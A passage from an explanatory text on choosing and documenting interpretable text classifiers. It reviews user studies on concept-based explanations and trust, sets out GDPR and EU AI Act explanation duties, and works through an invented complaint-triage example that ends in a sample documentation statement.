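Entity counts are the easiest to check because each has one correct value that depends only on the text. For a concept such as "expresses the writer's judgement", the builder first has to measure how often people agree, which could be done by having two people label the same hundred texts. If they agree on 85, the encoder cannot be expected to agree with either of them much more often. Learned dimensions that are named afterwards have no true value, so the definition of leakage, which compares a score with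 the true value, does not apply to them.

A builder can also combine entity counts with concepts in one logistic regression. In the news example, the dates and places could stay as counts, and a yes-or-no question about the writer's judgement could add information that the counts leave out. An opaque model would still answer that question, but the answer's weight in the regression would be visible, and an editor could correct the answer for a single text. Finding out whether editors make better decisions with such concepts would require a test with people.

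## Choosing a classifier and documenting what it can explain

An editor who can correct a concept score will not necessarily make better decisions. That depends on what the editor already knows and what they need to know. Other people who ask for explanations have different needs.

| Who asks | What they need to know | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which faults recur across many texts | Readable weights, name swaps, nearest training examples |
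| Auditor | Whether the builder's claims are true | Access to the classifier, tests with a random baseline, several seeds |
| Person acting on the output | Whether this particular label is wrong | The relevant passages, a confidence score, concepts they can correct |
| Person affected | Why the decision went this way and how to contest it | A counterfactual or a few named reasons, faithful to the deployed classifier |

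A classifier that suits one group may not suit another. An auditor can recompute every decision of a logistic regression over 28 style features, but a columnist whose article it mislabelled will learn little from a weight on the average concreteness of words. The columnist would learn more from a counterfactual, though a developer would need hundreds of them to find a pattern.

### Experiments with correctable concepts

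*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts help people who act on a classifier's output. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In another, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each classifier used logistic regression to compute the label from six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

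Each person classified ten items, eight that the classifier had labelled correctly and two that it had not. Random assignment determined how much help they received:

| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help raised accuracy significantly, with no significant differences among them. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. Copying the classifier every time would have given 80% accuracy, so the best groups beat the classifier alone by only about three points.

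Concepts did help people notice mistakes in the email task. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This advantage would matter less in normal use, because the classifier was 92.3% accurate on its full test set and the experiment deliberately included more of its mistakes. If people were as accurate on each kind of label, correct and incorrect, as they were in the experiment, both groups would be right about 85% of the time, and accepting every label would be more accurate. However, the researchers chose difficult emails, so people might do better on ordinary ones.

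People mostly changed the concepts that needed correcting. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the birds when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. In the email task, changing concepts didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because people can disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on birds to 86%, which was barely statistically significantly higher than the label-only group's. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That argument is not conclusive, since effort may help more in an unfamiliar task.

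They conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard for people, the concepts are easy to identify, and people use them. Entity counts are easy to identify, but an editor can usually tell news from opinion without help, so even an accurate table of counts might be of little use.

### More trust without better decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to predict from tables of facts whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

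The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The share of people who were more accurate than the model was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23–24% with persuasive ones, but these differences were not significant.

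*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar split between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation did not raise accuracy further, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after it. Judging by the reported statistics, the study had only about 27 participants. The explanation also always came last, so extra time to think may account for some of the added confidence.

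Reviews of earlier work also warn against using trust as the measure of success. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a comparison in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which results for trust, understanding and performance were often inconsistent.

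Interaction can reduce trust. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, people who changed concepts rated the classifier lower than the label-only group did on one of eight questions, which asked whether the classifier could outperform a novice. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) suggests that giving feedback can make a system's errors more noticeable. If the system does make those errors, lower trust is a good result.

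Explanations can improve decisions when they add information that people would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations added little information beyond the text and the AI's label. Most people can recognise a hostile review without highlighted words, but few know which words are typical of deceptive writing.

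Source material may sometimes be more useful than an explanation. Sun describes a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, who could all open the documents behind the AI's verdict. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. This correlation does not show that either source changed how much people relied on the AI.

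A builder can test an explanation by showing some staff only the label and others the label with the explanation. The test texts should include some the classifier is known to have mislabeled, and the builder should report staff accuracy separately for correct and incorrect labels. If the explanation only makes staff agree with the classifier more often, their accuracy will rise when the label is correct and fall when it is wrong.

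### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A telephone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

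The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty to explain a system applies even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

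The words "actually applied" suggest that a legally adequate explanation must be faithful as well as plausible. The Court did not discuss methods for explaining text classifiers, but the kind of explanation it suggested closely resembles a counterfactual. A builder can check a counterfactual by editing the text and rerunning the deployed classifier, even if it is a fine-tuned BERT.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Their instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. *Article 86* gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant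 decisions that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it includes decisions that are not fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The European Parliament and the Council postponed many of these rules in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Article 86 is in a chapter that was not postponed, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems that way do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The GDPR right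 already applies. After the Omnibus took effect, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

These provisions require an adequate explanation, but none requires a transparent model, meaning one that a person can recompute by hand. Neither the available formula of a logistic regression nor the millions of parameters in BERT is enough to determine whether the model complies with the GDPR. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among the ways to meet parts of Article 13. A transparent model makes a faithful explanation easier to produce, but someone still has to put it into plain language.

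### Which text classifiers the law covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat Annex III as an exhaustive list of uses. Classifiers that filter job applications, grade exam answers, rank emergency calls or assess claims for public benefits can fall under it. A spam filter or a classifier that separates news from opinion in an archive does not.

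The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, and the law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into predefined categories as an example. Many text classifiers still fall outside the exemption. Sorting job applications by language is probably procedural, but sorting them by the applicant's suitability influences the hiring decision. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if its task is narrow and procedural.

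Under the draft guidelines, several components count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A hybrid's builder therefore cannot avoid the rules by treating the entity recogniser and the classifier as separate products. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system low-risk. The Commission may still change these guidelines.

The GDPR right does not depend on Annex III. It could cover a classifier that rejects insurance claims based on claimants' letters, if nobody meaningfully reviews the result. It does not cover a topic label that leads to no significant decision about a person. According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is restricted to high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR right.

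### A worked choice for complaints

Suppose an ombudsman's office receives 40,000 complaints a year about energy suppliers. Staff read every complaint, urgent ones the same day and routine ones within ten working days. A complaint is urgent if, for example, a household has lost its heating. The office wants a classifier to sort the complaints into urgent and routine.

This use does not appear in Annex III. The GDPR right is harder to rule out, because the classifier alone sets the waiting time and because ten days without heating could count as a significant effect. The office therefore decides it must be able to explain each result to the customer.

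It compares three candidates. The first is a logistic regression over four entity counts and six yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the household lost heating?", which a language model answers. The second joins the same entity counts to a BERT embedding through a linear layer. The third is a fine-tuned BERT. These are invented results for 2,000 test complaints, 400 of them urgent:

| | Logistic regression | BERT with entity counts | BERT alone |
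|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Urgent complaints missed | 60 | 44 | 40 |
| Routine complaints marked urgent | 180 | 128 | 124 |
| Share of the score from readable features | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Correlation of explanations between seeds | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Labels changed by swapping the supplier's name | 0.4% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Labels changed by a matched paraphrase | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

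The office can reject the model that combines BERT with entity counts. It is no more accurate than BERT alone and almost as sensitive to suppliers' names, and 85% of its score comes from unnamed numbers. Its few readable features would make it look more transparent without making its decisions much easier to explain.

The logistic regression misses 20 more urgent complaints than BERT, which is a serious drawback. The office can reduce the number by lowering the score at which a complaint counts as urgent. For example, a threshold chosen on separate development texts might cut the misses to 40, the same as BERT, but mark 290 routine complaints as urgent. Accuracy would fall to 83.5%, but accuracy counts missing a household without heating and reading a routine complaint the same day as equally bad errors. The practical drawback would be a longer urgent queue, with about 52 of the 160 complaints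 received each working day instead of 39 with BERT.

If staff can handle 52, the logistic regression is the better choice. It misses no more of the urgent complaints than BERT does, and a supplier's name hardly affects how long a customer waits. Staff can also correct a wrong answer to one of the six questions, although the experiments with concepts suggest that many staff won't do so.

If staff can handle only 40, the office could retrain BERT with suppliers' names masked and repeat the tests. BERT would be defensible if swapping names then changed no more labels than paraphrasing did and the model still missed few complaints. The office could explain individual results with counterfactuals, but it would have to say that it cannot break the score down into named reasons.

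### The documentation statement

The office chooses the logistic regression and repeats the swap test at the new threshold, because different complaints are now close to it. Article 13 does not apply to this system, but its list of required information is a useful model. The statement could read:

> This classifier places complaints about energy suppliers in an urgent or a routine queue. It does not judge whether a complaint is justified, and staff read every complaint. We tested it on 2,000 complaints that we had not used to build it. It found 360 of the 400 urgent complaints and wrongly marked 290 of the 1,600 routine ones as urgent. We have not tested it on complaints written in languages other than English. The score is a weighted sum of four counts of names and dates and a language model's answers to six yes-or-no questions. Staff can see and recompute every part of the sum and can correct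 a wrong count or answer. Customers can ask which parts decided their queue and what change would have put their complaint in the other one. We cannot explain how the language model reaches its answers, or why the entity recogniser misses a particular name. On 300 complaints checked by hand, 9% had at least one wrong answer and 14% had at least one wrong count. In those cases, the explanation shows how the classifier calculated the score but describes the complaint incorrectly. Replacing the supplier's name changed the queue for 0.5% of complaints, but the language model reads the whole text, so it may still respond to other signs of who the supplier or customer is. The weights show how this classifier sorts complaints, not what makes a complaint urgent. We will repeat these tests whenever we change the classifier, the language model or the entity recogniser.
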